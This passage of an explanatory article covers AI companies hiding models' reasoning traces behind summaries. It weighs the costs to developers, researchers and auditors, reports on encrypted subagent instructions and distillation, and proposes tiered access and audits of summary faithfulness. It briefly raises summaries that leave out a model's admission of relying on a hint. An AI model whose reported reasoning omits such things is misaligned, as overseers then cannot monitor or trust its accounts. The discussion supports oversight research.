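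Charging for hidden reasoning is reasonable, since it uses computing power whether or not anyone reads it. But customers can't tell whether the reasoning was useful. If a model uses 20,000 tokens repeating itself over a badly worded instruction, they are billed the same way as 20,000 tokens used on a hard proof. The API reports the number of reasoning tokens, but customers can't verify it.

Hiding traces also makes prompts harder to debug. Willison called the policy a big step backwards for people who develop software with language models, because it hides key details of how the model handled a complex prompt. Google's guide advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the summary to see how the model broke down the task, but this helps only if the summary includes what the model misunderstood.

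Sometimes the summary doesn't arrive at all. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that they had requested summaries from o3 and received none. A respondent, apparently from OpenAI's staff, called this "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the model had access to tools such as web search, and said OpenAI had improved summaries for its GPT-5 models.

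Hiding reasoning traces also complicates the software. A model that works through several requests needs its earlier reasoning, but the developer doesn't have the text to send back. OpenAI therefore stores the reasoning or gives the developer an encrypted copy to return with the next request. If the developer switches to a different family of models, OpenAI's software discards the earlier reasoning. The developer could paste a readable trace into the new model's prompt. Goedecke, a developer, doesn't think keeping traces secret is necessarily wrong, but objects that OpenAI advertises its newer API as simpler when it is a workaround for that secrecy.

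OpenAI has since hidden another kind of intermediate output, the instructions one agent uses to assign work to another. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's coding tool that encrypts these instructions, so the developer can read what the second agent produced but not what the first one asked for. If the result is wrong, the developer can't tell whether the instruction was bad or the second agent failed to follow it. OpenAI had given no official explanation by July 2026, and developers who discussed the change online mostly assumed it was meant to prevent distillation.

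Researchers are more concerned about what the summaries leave out. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's traces were typically about four times as long as their summaries. For the vector problem above, the summary described a plan to compute the two vectors, set up a proportion and solve the equations, with the aim of making each step clear, but it contained none of the resulting numbers. The final answer included them, so a user checking the result would have learned more from the answer than from the summary.

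Other omissions would be harder to notice, such as a summary leaving out the model's admission that it relied on a hint. Asimov Addendum argues that outsiders have no tool for measuring how faithful summaries are to the traces, and that researchers need the full traces to find out whether the reasoning predicts bad answers.

These objections are stronger for developers and researchers than for most end users. A developer may run a prompt thousands of times and can learn from patterns across many traces, even if no single trace shows whether an answer is right. An end user usually has one answer to accept or reject, and the experiments on exam problems and radiology give little reason to expect the raw trace to help much with that decision.

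### Access for some people

AI companies have options between hiding every trace and publishing them all. Asimov Addendum proposes giving businesses full traces when they use AI for critical work, safety researchers enough data to test their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems decision processes they can audit. In 2025, Anthropic offered Claude 4 customers a limited version of the first idea. A contract can forbid a hospital or bank to train models on the traces or pass them on, and the AI company would know which customer to sue for a breach.

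Companies might help ordinary users by letting each customer open a few traces a day. That would be enough to investigate a suspicious answer but would slow down anyone trying to collect a training set, which takes thousands of traces. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen scored 67.0 percent on MATH500 after training on reconstructions from 5,000 GPT-5.4 mini responses, 77.6 percent with 10,000 and 80.8 percent with 15,000. A copier could spread requests over many accounts, so the company would also need to know who its customers are.

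An outside auditor could check the summaries without making any traces public. The auditor would compare a random sample of traces with their summaries and report how often a summary left out something important, such as an admitted guess or a failed check. If the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 1,000 pairs would usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points. Users would then know how far to trust the summaries in general, but not whether a particular summary had left out something important.
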